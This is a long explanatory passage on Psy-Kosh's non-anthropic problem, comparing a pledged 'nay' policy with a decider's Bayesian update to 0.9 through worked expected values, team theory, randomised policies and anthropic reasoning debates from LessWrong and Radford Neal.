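# Pledged strategies and Bayesian updating in a coin-flip game with designated deciders

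## The game and its two answers

Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem is a puzzle in decision theory and game theory about people who share a goal, agree on a plan, and then each learn something that seems to count against it. It is named after a commenter on LessWrong, an internet forum on rationality, probability and related philosophy, who proposed the first version in reply to an odder puzzle from 2009. In a later, simpler version, ten players want a charity to receive as much money as possible. Before a coin flip, they can work out that anyone who has to answer should say "nay". After the flip, any player who has to answer can work out, with seemingly equal care, that "yea" is better.

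### The rules

The ten players care only about how much the charity receives, and an extra dollar matters equally to all of them. They may agree beforehand on what to do. An organiser then puts each of them in a separate room and flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, he picks one player at random as a decider, who must answer "yea" or "nay". If it lands tails, he picks nine at random as deciders. Players who aren't picked have no say in that round.

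He tells each player her own role, but not how the coin landed or what role anyone else has, and players cannot send messages between rooms. A decider therefore knows that she has to answer, but not whether eight others are answering too or she alone decides.

The donation depends on the answers and, where the deciders say "yea", on the coin as well.

| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
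|---|---|---|
| Every decider says "yea" | $100 | $1000 |
| Every decider says "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| The deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

So "nay" is the safe answer and "yea" is a bet on tails. The bet pays off only if the coin lands tails and all nine deciders say "yea". If eight say "yea" and one says "nay", the charity gets nothing. On heads, the only decider's answer determines the donation.

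### Before the flip

Since the players cannot talk once they are in their rooms, they need to agree on a policy before the coin flip. A policy is a rule for what each of them will answer if she becomes a decider, and a pledge is a policy that they have promised one another to follow. The two obvious pledges are that everyone says "yea" if the organiser asks her, and that everyone says "nay".

To compare the two, the players can use expected value, which is the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Heads and tails each have probability 0.5, so:

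- pledge "yea": 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1000 = $550
- pledge "nay": 0.5 × $700 + 0.5 × $700 = $700

An expected value of $550 means that the average donation over a great many rounds would be close to $550, not that any single round would end with that amount. "Nay" is the better answer because "yea" brings in $300 more than "nay" on tails but $600 less on heads. Since heads and tails are equally likely, "yea" brings in $150 less per round on average.

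This is the ex ante comparison, which the players make before the flip and the selection, when all they know about the coin is that it is fair. They pledge "nay" and go to their rooms.

### After the selection

The organiser now tells one of the players that she is a decider. When she entered the room, her credence in tails (the probability she assigned to it) was 0.5. Her chance of being selected as a decider was 9 in 10 if the coin landed tails, but only 1 in 10 if it landed heads.

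What she needs is a conditional probability: the probability of tails given that she is a decider. Bayes' rule supplies it. She takes the probability that the coin lands tails and she becomes a decider, and divides it by the probability that she becomes a decider at all:

P(tails | decider) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9

Counting cases gives the same result. In a thousand rounds, the coin should land heads about 500 times, and she should be the lone decider in about 50 of those rounds. It should land tails about 500 times, and she should be one of the nine deciders in about 450 of those. So she hears that she is a decider in about 500 rounds, of which about 450 are tails rounds. Replacing an old credence with the one conditional on what one has learned, as she does here, is called conditionalisation. It is the standard account of how a rational person responds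 to evidence.

With the new credence she goes back to the comparison that the group made earlier:

- "yea": 0.9 × $1000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910
- "nay": 0.9 × $700 + 0.1 × $700 = $700

The extra $300 on tails now has nine times the weight of the lost $600 on heads, and "yea" comes out ahead by $210. This is the ex post comparison, from the position of a player who knows her own role but still does not know how the coin landed. (Economists often call that stage "interim" and keep "ex post" for the time when everything is known.)

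Any other deciders have the same evidence and can do the same calculation. If they all act on it, the group that pledged "nay" will answer "yea" in every round, and the charity will receive $550 on average instead of $700.

### Why neither sum looks wrong

The case for the pledge is easy to check from outside. An accountant who records only the donations, and never learns who the deciders are, will find that groups that always say "nay" raise more than groups that always say "yea". The players also seem to have overlooked nothing when they made the pledge. They knew that some of them would become deciders and that each decider would learn her role, and they chose their answer for that situation.

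There is also a good case for the decider's calculation. She uses the same payoffs as the group did and changes only the weights, by applying a textbook rule to ordinary evidence. The $1000 figure requires the other eight deciders to say "yea" too, but they share her goals and information, so she has some reason to expect them to reach the same conclusion.

The LessWrong contributor Benya spells out that line of thought in *SUDT* (2014), an essay on a simplified decision theory, using more extreme numbers. The coin has a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing heads, and there are a million players. On heads, the organiser asks all of them to choose between H and T; on tails, he asks one of them, picked at random. If everyone he asks names the side on which the coin landed, humanity has a splendid future; otherwise it perishes. Before the flip, the best plan is to answer T, which succeeds 999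 times in 1000. But a player who is asked was certain to be asked if the coin landed heads, and had only a one-in-a-million chance of being asked if it landed tails. Taking the coin's bias into account, she gets odds of about 1000 to 1 for heads. She is now nearly certain that H would save everyone, and she can expect the other players, who are all good reasoners, to agree. Through a series of routine steps, she has gone from near-certain success with T to near-certain success with H.

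One tempting argument for the pledge appeals to consistency. A way of deciding that favors "nay" before the flip and "yea" after it is dynamically inconsistent, because anyone who uses it can foresee that she will have reason to abandon her plans. The group does better if nobody reasons this way. On this argument, the pledge is right and the decider must be mistaken.

This may well be correct about what the group should want, but it doesn't identify a mistake. We can't tell which ranking to give up just from the fact that the two conflict. In daily life it is often the earlier one. If hikers agree to take the ridge path and then hear a storm warning, they do well to go through the valley instead, and nobody calls them inconsistent.

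Had the hikers thought of storms beforehand, they would have agreed on "the ridge, unless we hear a warning", and their plan would already have allowed for the warning when it came. A single person who plans carefully for every piece of news she might receive does not normally find, when the news arrives, that the plan was wrong. The ten players did plan for the news. "Nay, if I become a decider" is an instruction for exactly the player who has just done the second sum, yet she now seems to have reason to ignore it. Something in her reasoning must break the usual match between a good plan and a good decision at the moment of acting. It could be the credence of 0.9, how she uses it, or her assumption about the other deciders. Consistency alone does not show which. In the LessWrong post that put the puzzle in terms of deciders, a reader who defended the pledge on grounds of consistency was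 explicitly still required to find the error in the decider's calculation.

### Copies, marbles and deciders

The demand makes more sense once we know that the puzzle's first version led to the conclusion that the update itself was at fault. That version belongs to anthropics, which LessWrong's *Anthropics* index describes as the study of what we can infer from the fact that we make observations of a given kind at all. The index dates the puzzle to 8 September 2009 and credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder.

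Yudkowsky's dilemma begins with one person. While she sleeps, an experimenter makes twenty copies of her. Instead of flipping a coin, he uses a binary digit of pi that she has never looked up. If the digit is 1, which counts as heads, he puts eighteen copies in green rooms and two in red rooms. If it is 0, he reverses the numbers. She wakes up in a green room. The experimenter then asks every copy in a green room whether he should pay $1 to each of them and take $3 from each copy in a red room. He does so only if they all agree. The copies care about one another's money as much as their own.

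If the copies accept the deal, together they gain $12 on heads (18 × $1 − 2 × $3) and lose $52 on tails (2 × $1 − 18 × $3). Before she falls asleep, she gives each case a probability of 0.5, so the expected result is a loss of $20 and she wants her copies to refuse. When she wakes and sees green walls, she may reason that eighteen of the twenty copies see green on heads and only two on tails, and so become 90% confident of heads. The expected result is then a gain of $5.60 (0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52), and she wants to accept.

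Yudkowsky first suspected double counting, since the number of copies in green rooms affects both the probability and the size of the payout. A variant without payments to copies removes that suspicion. In it, the copies care only about the number of paperclips, and the deal creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails, with a penalty of five if the answers differ. A copy in a green room then expects a gain of 0.6 paperclips from a unanimous "yes", but before the experiment the same policy has an expected value of minus one.

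He took the conflict as an argument against the update. Someone who changes her credence on waking in a green room would, if she could choose in advance, prefer to be someone who does not. Perhaps, then, one should not treat finding oneself in a certain place as evidence at all. This made him uneasy, because a reasoner who gives up such inferences also loses the obvious reply to the suggestion that she is a Boltzmann brain, a mind formed for a moment by chance movements of matter, complete with false memories.

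Psy-Kosh replied in the comments under the dilemma that the copies were not needed. In Psy-Kosh's version, twenty different people can discuss strategy for as long as they like. There are two buckets, one with eighteen green marbles and two red, the other with eighteen red and two green, and the unknown digit determines which bucket the organiser brings out. Each person draws one marble without looking and keeps it. Everyone with a green marble then gets the same offer as in the original dilemma. All the figures stay the same, including the loss of $20 beforehand and the gain of $5.60 afterwards.

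Few people, however, would tell someone holding a green marble to ignore it. She has drawn from one of two buckets, and green marbles are nine times as common in the first as in the second. If the conflict were a good reason not to update in the green room, it would be an equally good reason not to update on the marble, and it would then count against Bayesian reasoning about unknown facts of this sort in general, not just anthropic reasoning. Yudkowsky added a note to his text saying that Psy-Kosh had turned the dilemma into a non-anthropic one. The pseudonymous writer Ape in the coat retells the exchange in *Anthropical paradoxes are paradoxes of probability theory* (2023) and treats the two versions as the same problem. Ape in the coat accepts 90% as the right credence in both and infers that the mistake must lie somewhere other than in the update.

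The game with deciders simplifies the marble game further. Its ratio of nine deciders to one matches the marble game's ratio of eighteen green marbles to two. An ordinary coin replaces the digit of pi, and a donation to one charity replaces payments among the players, so no player's own money is at stake.

The small game that remains raises three questions. What does a player learn when the organiser makes her a decider, and should it give her a credence of 0.9 in tails? What may she assume about the other deciders, given that the $1000 is paid only if all nine deciders say "yea"? If she has promised to say "nay", does the promise still give her a reason to do so once she expects the charity to get more if she breaks it?

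## How a shared policy is valued before the coin flip

Before the flip, the group compared two pledges, one where everyone says "yea" and one where everyone says "nay", with one line of arithmetic for each. Ten people could agree on many other plans, such as having some promise "yea" and the rest "nay", or having each person roll a die in her room to choose her answer. Comparing all of these takes a general method. Benya, who devised the version with a million players, wrote one out with full definitions.

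### The recipe

The method needs these ingredients:

- Possible worlds, each with a prior probability. A world fixes everything that chance decides, which here means how the coin lands and whom the organiser picks.
- Situations in which someone has to choose. A situation consists of everything the chooser perceives and remembers at that moment. The game has ten of them, one for each player who might hear that she is a decider.
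- The acts open to the chooser in each situation, here "yea" and "nay".
- Policies, each of them now a function that assigns one act to every situation.
- An outcome for every pair of world and policy.
- A utility for every outcome, which is a number for how good it is. Since the players value every dollar equally, the size of the donation will do.

The value of a policy is its expected utility over the worlds:

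value(policy) = sum over all worlds w of P(w) × utility(outcome of the policy in w)

The players should adopt the policy with the highest value.

The formula uses the probabilities of worlds. It doesn't use the probability that a player assigns to tails after the organiser has spoken to her, so a policy can be valued without settling that number. The formula also values the policy as a whole, because on tails the donation depends on nine answers together and no single answer has a value of its own.

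Benya admits that a problem set up this way hardly looks like a puzzle. The definitions don't mark which situations arise in which world, so a player's discovery that she is in one of them changes nothing. The recipe is therefore a weak argument against the decider who wants to say "yea". She can accept every number it produces and still ask why she should keep using prior probabilities when she has better ones.

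The LessWrong recipe has nearly the same structure as a problem in team theory, a branch of economics and control engineering that studies people who share an objective but not their information. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) lists the parts of a team problem: the members, each member's strategy and information, their shared objective, and whether they can communicate. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) expresses the same structure in symbols. Nature draws a state ξ from a known distribution. Member i observes only some function of it, y_i = η_i(ξ), and her strategy γ_i turns that observation into an action, u_i = γ_i(y_i). A team-optimal solution is a list of strategies, one per member, that gives the best expected result.

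In the coin-flip game, ξ is the coin together with the organiser's picks, and y_i is what he tells player i about her role. The team optimum is the policy that Benya's recipe selects. Both methods plan for the ten players as if they were one person who will later be in several rooms and will forget in each what she learned in the others. Game theorists have treated bridge partners the same way, as a single player who forgets one hand while playing the other.

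### Twenty cases

The organiser always singles out one player, the odd one out, who is the only decider on heads and the only non-decider on tails. The coin can land in two ways and any of the ten players can be the odd one out, so there are twenty possible worlds, each with probability 1/20.

Now follow one player, Ruth, through all twenty.

| Coin | Odd one out | Cases | Ruth's role | Donation if all pledge "yea" | Donation if all pledge "nay" |
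|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Ruth | 1 | decider | $100 | $700 |
| Heads | one of the other nine | 9 | no say | $100 | $700 |
| Tails | one of the other nine | 9 | decider | $1000 | $700 |
| Tails | Ruth | 1 | no say | $1000 | $700 |

Ruth is a decider in ten of the twenty cases, one with heads and nine with tails. If the group has pledged "yea", the average donation over those ten is

(1 × $100 + 9 × $1000) / 10 = $910

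In the other ten she has no say. Nine of them are heads cases and one is a tails case, and the average donation is

(9 × $100 + 1 × $1000) / 10 = $190

Each half has probability 0.5, so the expected value is 0.5 × $910 + 0.5 × $190 = $550, the figure the group calculated before the flip. Pledging "nay" yields $700 in all twenty cases, and so in either half.

The $910 figure is correct as the average donation under the pledge "yea" in the rounds in which Ruth is a decider. Some writers dispute whether Ruth should hold a credence of 0.9 in tails, but the two averages don't depend on that dispute because they come from counting equally likely cases. On average, "yea" beats "nay" by $210 in the half of cases where Ruth is a decider and loses by $510 in the half where she has no say, so overall it yields $150 less.

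The same holds for each of the other nine players. The pledge "yea" brings in $550 on average overall, but $910 on average in the rounds where any given player is a decider. This is possible for every player because their decider rounds overlap: a tails round has nine deciders, while a heads round has only one. If all ten players went through the twenty cases and wrote down the donation each time they were deciders, they would make 100 entries, 90 of them from tails rounds. The entries would average $910, although only half the rounds were tails.

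The same effect occurs in schools. If one class has nine pupils and another has one, the average class size is five, but the average pupil is in a class of 8.2, because nine of the ten pupils are in the larger class. Both averages are correct, but a head teacher who pays for classrooms by the class would be unwise to budget using the average across pupils. Similarly, the charity receives its money by the round, so the policy should be valued by its average across rounds.

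### The half in which she has no say

Ruth's $910 leaves out the rounds in which she isn't a decider. In nine out of ten of these, the coin lands heads and somebody else decides alone. So when Ruth hears that she isn't a decider, Bayes' rule makes her 90% confident of heads, just as it would have made her 90% confident of tails if she had been one. She would like the decider to say "nay", which would bring in $700 instead of $100 if the coin landed heads, but she has no way to tell the decider this.

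On heads, the single decider is the only player whose evidence favours the wrong side of the coin. She has been told the same thing as the nine deciders on tails, so she leans towards tails, which would be correct for them. On tails, the nine deciders lean the right way and the one misled player has no say. Nine players therefore lean the right way and one leans the wrong way in each of the twenty cases. A player who followed her own evidence would guess the coin correctly nine times in ten, but the deciders lean the right way only half the time, because on heads the organiser always asks the misled player.

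The group gains nothing from evidence that is useful to each member individually. If the ten players could pool what they know, they could tell how the coin landed by counting the deciders, since there are nine on tails and one on heads. They would then say "yea" on tails and "nay" on heads, for an average of $850. But each player knows only her own role, and the one decider on heads hears the same message as the nine on tails. A player who has resolved how to answer that message will therefore give the same answer whichever way the coin landed.

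Manfred's *Zero-sum conversion* suggests looking at the game from the organiser's side to account for the missing cases. Suppose the organiser counts every dollar donated to charity as a loss. The best policy for the players is then the worst one for him. He has no role to discover and nothing to update on. Before he flips the fair coin, he expects to lose $550 on average if the group says "yea" and $700 if it says "nay", so the players should choose "nay". His calculation covers all twenty cases, including those in which Ruth is not a decider.

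This trick works well as a check on the arithmetic, but it adds no further support. One reader of Manfred's essay objected that the result depends on choosing an organiser who hasn't seen the coin. An organiser who has seen it compares either $1000 or $100 with $700, and the players don't know which. Requiring an organiser who hasn't seen the coin therefore amounts to requiring prior probabilities, with a minus sign in front of every payoff. Another reader observed that a decider could still think she had learned something about the coin that would help her make the organiser suffer more. Manfred accepted that the trick only restated updateless reasoning, which chooses the best policy by the prior probabilities.

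### When the players promise different answers

A policy assigns "yea" or "nay" to each of the ten players, and different players can have different answers, so there are 2^10 = 1024 policies. Because the organiser picks at random, a policy's value depends only on k, the number of players assigned "yea".

On heads, the sole decider is one of the k "yea" players with probability k/10, so the average donation is $700 − $60k. On tails, the charity gets money only if all nine deciders agree. In a divided group, that happens only if one player disagrees with the other nine and the organiser leaves her out.

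When k = 1, the lone "yea" player is the decider on heads one time in ten, so the average payoff is 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $700 = $640. On tails, the organiser leaves her out one time in ten, and the nine deciders all say "nay" and earn $700. The other nine times, she is a decider, so the answers conflict and the payoff is $0. The tails average is therefore $70, and the policy is worth ($640 + $70) / 2 = $355.

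With k = 9, only one player is a "nay" player. The heads average is 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $700 = $160. On tails, the organiser leaves her out one time in ten and the other nine earn $1000, for an average of $100. The policy is therefore worth $130, the mean of the two averages. With two to eight "yea" players, at least one person on each side remains no matter whom the organiser leaves out, so tails pays nothing.

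| Players who would say "yea" | Average on heads | Average on tails | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | $700 | $700 |
| 1 | $640 | $70 | $355 |
| 2 | $580 | $0 | $290 |
| 5 | $400 | $0 | $200 |
| 8 | $220 | $0 | $110 |
| 9 | $160 | $100 | $130 |
| 10 | $100 | $1000 | $550 |

Everyone saying "nay" is the best of the 1024 policies, and no other policy ties with it. That matters in a game without communication, because if several policies tied for best, the players could not use the recipe to work out which one the others would follow. Everyone saying "yea" comes second, far above any policy in which some say "yea" and others say "nay", so a group does worse if only some members keep the pledge than if all or none do.

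A divided group does much better in Benya's million-player game. There the organiser usually asks only one person, so if half the million would answer T, the group still succeeds almost half the time. Once 1,002 players would answer T, the group does better than if everyone had answered H. In the ten-player game, by contrast, if everyone starts from the pledge "yea", the first two players to switch to "nay" each lower the group's expected donation, and it is still only $355 when nine have switched.

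### Leaving the answer to chance

The players could also agree to randomise. Suppose that each of them, if she becomes a decider, says "yea" with probability p and "nay" otherwise, using her own private die. On heads there is one answer, and the expected donation is 100p + 700(1−p). On tails all nine say "yea" with probability p^9 and all nine say "nay" with probability (1−p)^9. In every other case they disagree and the charity gets nothing. Averaging over the coin gives

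V(p) = ½[100p + 700(1−p)] + ½[1000p^9 + 700(1−p)^9]

| p | V(p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | $700 |
| 0.01 | $667 |
| 0.05 | $556 |
| 0.1 | $456 |
| 0.5 | $202 |
| 0.713 | $160 |
| 0.9 | $274 |
| 0.95 | $380 |
| 1 | $550 |

The curve falls from $700 at p = 0 to a minimum of about $160 near p = 0.713, then rises to $550 at p = 1. Its second derivative, 36,000p^7 + 25,200(1−p)^7, is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so the curve has only one minimum and its local maxima are at the ends.

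Because a policy's value changes steeply near the ends, even occasional mistakes reduce it noticeably. If the players have pledged "nay" but each has a 1% chance of saying the wrong word, the charity loses about $33 a round on average. With a 5% chance, the pledge is worth only about $6 more than a "yea" pledge carried out without mistakes. The same 5% chance of a mistake reduces the value of the "yea" pledge to $380.

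No amount of randomising can beat $700. If each of the ten players rolls a die to decide, they are in effect drawing one of the 1024 fixed policies at random, so the expected value is an average of those policies' values and cannot exceed the largest of them. This remains true if the players use different probabilities, or if they roll one die together before they separate. A shared coin toss between "all yea" and "all nay" is worth $625. That is far more than the $202 from ten private tosses, because the players always agree, but less than they would get from always choosing "nay".

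The shape of V(p) also affects what a single player could gain by departing from the pledge. Team theorists call a set of strategies person-by-person optimal if no member can improve on it alone. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* equates this property with an equilibrium. A policy can be person-by-person optimal without being the best one for the team.

### A game in which the dice help

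Randomising does help in some close relatives of this game. Radford Neal (2023) discusses one in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*. In Psy-Kosh's marble game, either eighteen or two people have green balls, and they must all accept the bet or no money changes hands. Neal reverses the payoffs, so that the group wins $3 for each red ball and loses $1 for each green one. If all the green-ball holders always accept, the group loses $12 when there are eighteen of them and gains $52 when there are two, for an average gain of $20.

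They can do better by each independently accepting with probability p. The expected gain is then 26p² − 6p^18, which peaks at $21.09 when p is about 0.955. At that value, two people both accept about 91% of the time, but eighteen people all accept only about 44% of the time. The bet therefore usually goes ahead when few people hold green balls, which is when the group gains from it, and often doesn't when many do. None of the players has to know how many green balls there are.

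This example shows only that dice can beat the fixed policies in which everybody does the same thing, so it doesn't contradict the argument about averages. Some fixed policy must still do at least as well as the dice. Suppose the group appoints one person who always refuses if she has a green ball, while the others always accept. When there are eighteen green balls, she has a green one nine times in ten and stops the losing bet. When there are only two, she has a red ball nine times in ten, and the winning bet goes ahead. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.9 × $52 − 0.5 × 0.1 × $12 = $22.80, which is better than the dice. Randomising is useful to a group that can't give its members different roles.

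A reader of Neal's essay described another variant, which keeps the original payoffs but lets the bet go ahead if at least one green-ball holder accepts. If each holder accepts 1% of the time, somebody accepts in about one round in six when there are eighteen holders but in only one round in fifty when there are two. The group then gains about 48 cents on average, compared with an average loss of $20 when everyone accepts. A fixed division of roles again does better. If one appointed person accepts whenever she has a green ball and nobody else ever does, the group expects to gain $2.80. This is half the $5.60 that a green-ball holder calculated after her update, because the appointed person has a green ball in half of all rounds, and in those rounds her choice alone determines whether the bet goes ahead.

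Ape in the coat objected that Neal had solved a more convenient problem than the original. Yudkowsky had suggested a rule under which everyone loses $50 if the answers conflict, which makes using private dice a bad idea. Neal replied that he didn't consider the penalty part of the basic problem. That is debatable for the marble game, but the rules of the game with deciders include the penalty.

Even without the penalty, appointing a refuser would not help the ten players. It worked in Neal's reversed game because the refuser was most likely to hold a green ball when the bet was bad. Among the ten players, someone appointed to say "nay" while the rest say "yea" is a decider in nine out of ten tails draws, when "yea" would have earned $1000, but in only one out of ten heads draws, when her "nay" would help. If a single "nay" on tails secured the full $700 instead of nothing, her group would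 still average only $445, compared with $550 if everyone said "yea".

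## What a player learns on being made a decider

Ruth's argument for "yea" depends on her credence after the organiser has spoken to her, because it gives tails a weight of 0.9. The calculations in favour of the pledge don't use that credence. If 0.9 were wrong and her credence should be 0.5, she would repeat the group's calculation and say "nay", and there would be no puzzle.

### Checking the 0.9

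Suppose Ruth plays many rounds. Each time she learns her role, she writes down her credence in tails, 0.9 if she is a decider and 0.1 if she isn't, and later checks how the coin landed. She will write each number in about half the rounds. The coin will have landed tails in about nine in ten of the rounds where she wrote 0.9 and about one in ten of those where she wrote 0.1.

Ruth's average entry is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the credence she had when she entered the room. The average equals the starting credence for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, a result that writers on LessWrong call the conservation of expected evidence. If Ruth could foresee that the organiser's message would raise her credence on average, she would already have a reason to raise it before hearing him.

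The same rule counts against leaving a decider's credence at 0.5. If Ruth's credence fell to 0.1 when she was not a decider and stayed at 0.5 when she was, it would average 0.3. She could then predict, before the coin flip, that her credence would shift towards heads on average. The average stays at 0.5 only if her credence rises to 0.9 when she is a decider.

A reader who argued with Psy-Kosh about the marble game gave a smaller example, though in defence of the opposite view. Two people draw one marble each. One marble is green, and the other is green if a coin lands heads and red if it lands tails. Someone always draws green, so the reader thought that a plan for whoever holds green should treat the coin as even. But the reader granted that it would be foolish to draw red and still be unsure about the coin. That admission determines what someone who draws green should believe. Any given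 person draws red a quarter of the time and then knows that the coin landed tails. In the other three quarters, her credence in heads must be two thirds, because 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

One reader of the post about deciders raised another doubt, that the organiser's message might be filtered evidence. Such evidence misleads people who ignore how it reached them, as when a salesman introduces a buyer only to his satisfied customers. After someone replied that every player learns her role, whatever it is, the reader dropped the objection and came to accept 90%.

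Suppose the organiser filtered the news by choosing one decider at random in each round and telling only her about her role. On heads, Ruth would hear from him with probability 1/10. On tails, she would have to be one of the nine deciders and also be the one he chose, which again has probability 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10. Hearing from him would therefore leave her probability of tails at 0.5. In the actual game, he informs all nine deciders on tails and the single decider on heads, so hearing from him raises her probability of tails to 0.9.

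### Someone is always a decider

Ape in the coat accepts the update and still thinks that the decider puts the wrong probability into her sum. The argument is about green marbles, but it carries over to deciders without change. "I am a decider" is news to Ruth, since it is false in half of all rounds. "Someone is a decider" is true in every round, and learning what was already certain changes nothing:

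P(tails | I am a decider) = 0.9

P(tails | someone is a decider) = P(tails) = 0.5

The deciders' answers determine the donation, and there are deciders whichever way the coin lands. When Ruth is not a decider, someone else faces the same question with the same evidence. Ape in the coat concludes that the relevant probability for the group's bet is that of "a Decider", meaning a person who was always going to be asked, and that Ruth's own updated probability is irrelevant. Such a person learns nothing from being asked. If she moved to 0.9 every time, her credence would rise predictably, which would violate the conservation of expected evidence.

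Ruth is a decider, yet a Decider's probability can differ from hers. To explain the difference, Ape in the coat compares two people who meet in a room. A random draw sent the first person there, while the second was going there anyway. The same observation in that room may be evidence to the first person but not to the second.

To show that a player needs both numbers, Ape in the coat adds a private bet. Each person guesses how the coin landed and wins $10 if she is right or loses $10 if she is wrong. In the ten-player game, a decider would guess tails and expect to gain 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8. A player with no say would guess heads and expect the same gain. Nine of the ten players would guess correctly however the coin landed, so the group would win $90 and lose $10.

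If the players ignored their roles when guessing, they would only break even on average. Suppose they also give their private winnings to the charity. The table shows the probability of tails that a decider uses for each bet. For the guess, a decider uses 0.9 and a player with no say uses 0.1.

| For her private guess | For the group's decision | Charity's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $550 + $80 = $630 |
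| 0.5 | 0.5 | $700 + $0 = $700 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | $700 + $80 = $780 |

A player who uses the same probability for both bets earns less than one who uses 0.9 for her own guess and 0.5 for the group's bet.

### Two numbers for one coin

The arithmetic is right, but 0.5 and 0.9 cannot both be Ruth's degree of belief that this coin landed tails. If a ticket pays $10 for tails, she should be glad to buy it for $8 at a credence of 0.9 and to sell it for $6 at a credence of 0.5. A bookmaker who sold it to her and then bought it back at those prices would make $2 without knowing anything about the coin.

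Ape in the coat can avoid this trap because the group's decision is not a ticket on the coin. The 0.5 is the share of tails rounds among all the rounds in which a policy will operate. Ruth can know that share and still be 90% confident of tails in this round, just as a doctor can be nearly sure that one patient has flu while knowing that most of her patients don't.

On this reading, the argument is only against using the decider's credence to weigh the group's options, not against the credence itself. But if she uses weights of 0.5 instead, she repeats the calculation that the players did before they went to their rooms. Telling Ruth to use a Decider's probability therefore amounts to telling her to follow the policy that was best beforehand. She wanted to know why she should still follow it now that she has learned something. It doesn't help her much to hear that a person who was always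 going to be asked would have learned nothing, because the organiser could have left Ruth out.

The distinction is still real. In one reader's version of the puzzle, an outsider may open one door of her choice before answering for all the players. If she finds a decider, she should become 90% confident of tails and say "yea". If she finds a player with no say, she should say "nay". Each happens half the time, and she earns $910 on average in the first case and $700 in the second. Her overall average is therefore $805, which is more than the players can achieve in their separate rooms. If the organiser instead always leads her to a decider's door, she learns nothing from finding a decider there and should say "nay" every time.

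Ruth has the same evidence as the outsider who chose her own door, because nobody arranged for Ruth in particular to be a decider. But the organiser questions deciders in every round, as if he were leading someone to their doors. So although her evidence is good, the group cannot gain by having every decider act on it. If Ruth lowered her credence to 0.5, she would reach the right answer for the group but be wrong about the coin.

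It would also require her to reason from less than she knows. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) gives an example of how this can go wrong. You are a subject in an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with every number equally likely beforehand. Each subject, alone in a room, flips a coin three times and records the results. You record heads, tails, tails. What should you now believe about the number of subjects?

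If you condition only on someone having recorded that sequence, twenty subjects become about seven times as probable as one, since a larger group is more likely to produce any given sequence. Neal calls this reasoning invalid. You had to record some sequence, and yours had a 1 in 8 chance however many other subjects there were. But your recruitment is evidence. If the experimenters drew their subjects from a fixed pool, your chance of being chosen was proportional to the number they wanted, so twenty subjects are now twenty times as probable as one. Deciders are likewise drawn from a pool of ten players, so being made one is evidence about how many there are.

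Ape in the coat blames much of the confusion on the word "I". Neal reaches the same result without that word, by conditioning on the existence of a subject with all of your memories and traits. The same method works for Ruth. "There is a decider who remembers everything that Ruth remembers" has a probability of 0.9 on tails and 0.1 on heads, so it supports tails as strongly as "I am a decider" does. "Someone is a decider" is weak evidence because it doesn't specify who the decider is, and it would be equally weak for an outsider.

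Two readers replied to Ape in the coat about what the bets can prove. The first objected that a bet on what "I" should believe ought to concern the bettor's own winnings, and that anyone who adds up everyone's winnings is tacitly assuming that "I" am a random sample from the group. This objection is weak in the marble game, where each person does draw at random. The second denied that there is a correct probability apart from some purpose. On this view, if different bets call for different numbers, "How probable is tails?" is an incomplete question until somebody states the stakes. Ape in the coat answered that a fair coin has a probability of one half whether or not anyone bets on it, and that a long series of simulated rounds can check a probability without any money. The second reader replied that someone still has to choose what to count. That is true, but Ruth is asking about the coin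 in a round in which she is a decider, so those are the rounds to count.

### Refusing to update

A rival diagnosis of Yudkowsky's rooms dilemma, also from LessWrong, is that a copy in a green room should not update at all. On this view, there are copies in green rooms whatever the digit of pi is, and no process selects a self and places it in one room rather than another, so "I am in a green room" is no evidence about the digit. She should keep her probability at 0.5 and choose the answer with the best total result over both cases, assuming that all copies in green rooms will answer alike. She then refuses the experimenter's deal, as she had planned.

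A critic tested this with a separate bet for each copy in a green room. Each of these copies wins one unit on heads and loses three on tails, and her answer affects nobody else. With a credence of 0.5 in heads, she expects to lose one unit, and with a credence of 0.9, she expects to gain 0.6. Before falling asleep, anyone who cared about the copies would want them to accept, because eighteen of them win on heads and only two lose on tails. Their expected total gain is 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 6 = 6 units.

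The diagnosis's author replied that copies who care about one another will accept the bet even with a credence of 0.5, since each of them counts all eighteen wins and both losses. The critic thought this was a roundabout way of acting as if the probability were 90%. Selfish copies were harder for this view to handle. Suppose the original person wakes in a random room among nineteen copies and cares only about herself. Beforehand, she wants to accept the bet if she sees green, but once she sees green, a credence of 0.5 leads her to refuse. The author conceded that this was inconsistent.

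The concession matters for the ten-player game, where everyone is an original person. Suppose Ruth is offered a private bet that pays her $1 on tails and costs her $3 on heads. Before the flip, the plan to accept if she becomes a decider has an expected value of 0.5 × (0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $3) = $0.30. If she then becomes a decider and refuses to update, she will turn the bet down and abandon a good plan, even though the rule against updating was supposed to keep her faithful to her plans.

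### Whom a player should count

The rooms dilemma also invites a dispute about self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated a principle for such cases, the self-sampling assumption: one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in one's "reference class". Neal shows how much the answer depends on the choice of class. With d for the number of deciders and c for the number of people in the class, the formula for the ten-player game is

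P(tails | decider) = ½(d/c on tails) / [½(d/c on tails) + ½(d/c on heads)]

If the class contains all ten players, the fraction of its members who are deciders, d/c, is 9/10 on tails and 1/10 on heads, and the probability of tails is 0.9. If the class contains only deciders, d/c is 1 on both tails and heads, and the probability of tails is 0.5.

Some philosophers add a self-indication assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence that the class has many members. This multiplies the weight of each case by c, so the class size cancels, leaving 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 for both classes. Neal regards both assumptions as makeshift. He argues that the choice of a reference class doesn't express any belief about the world, so it shouldn't change one's beliefs about the world.

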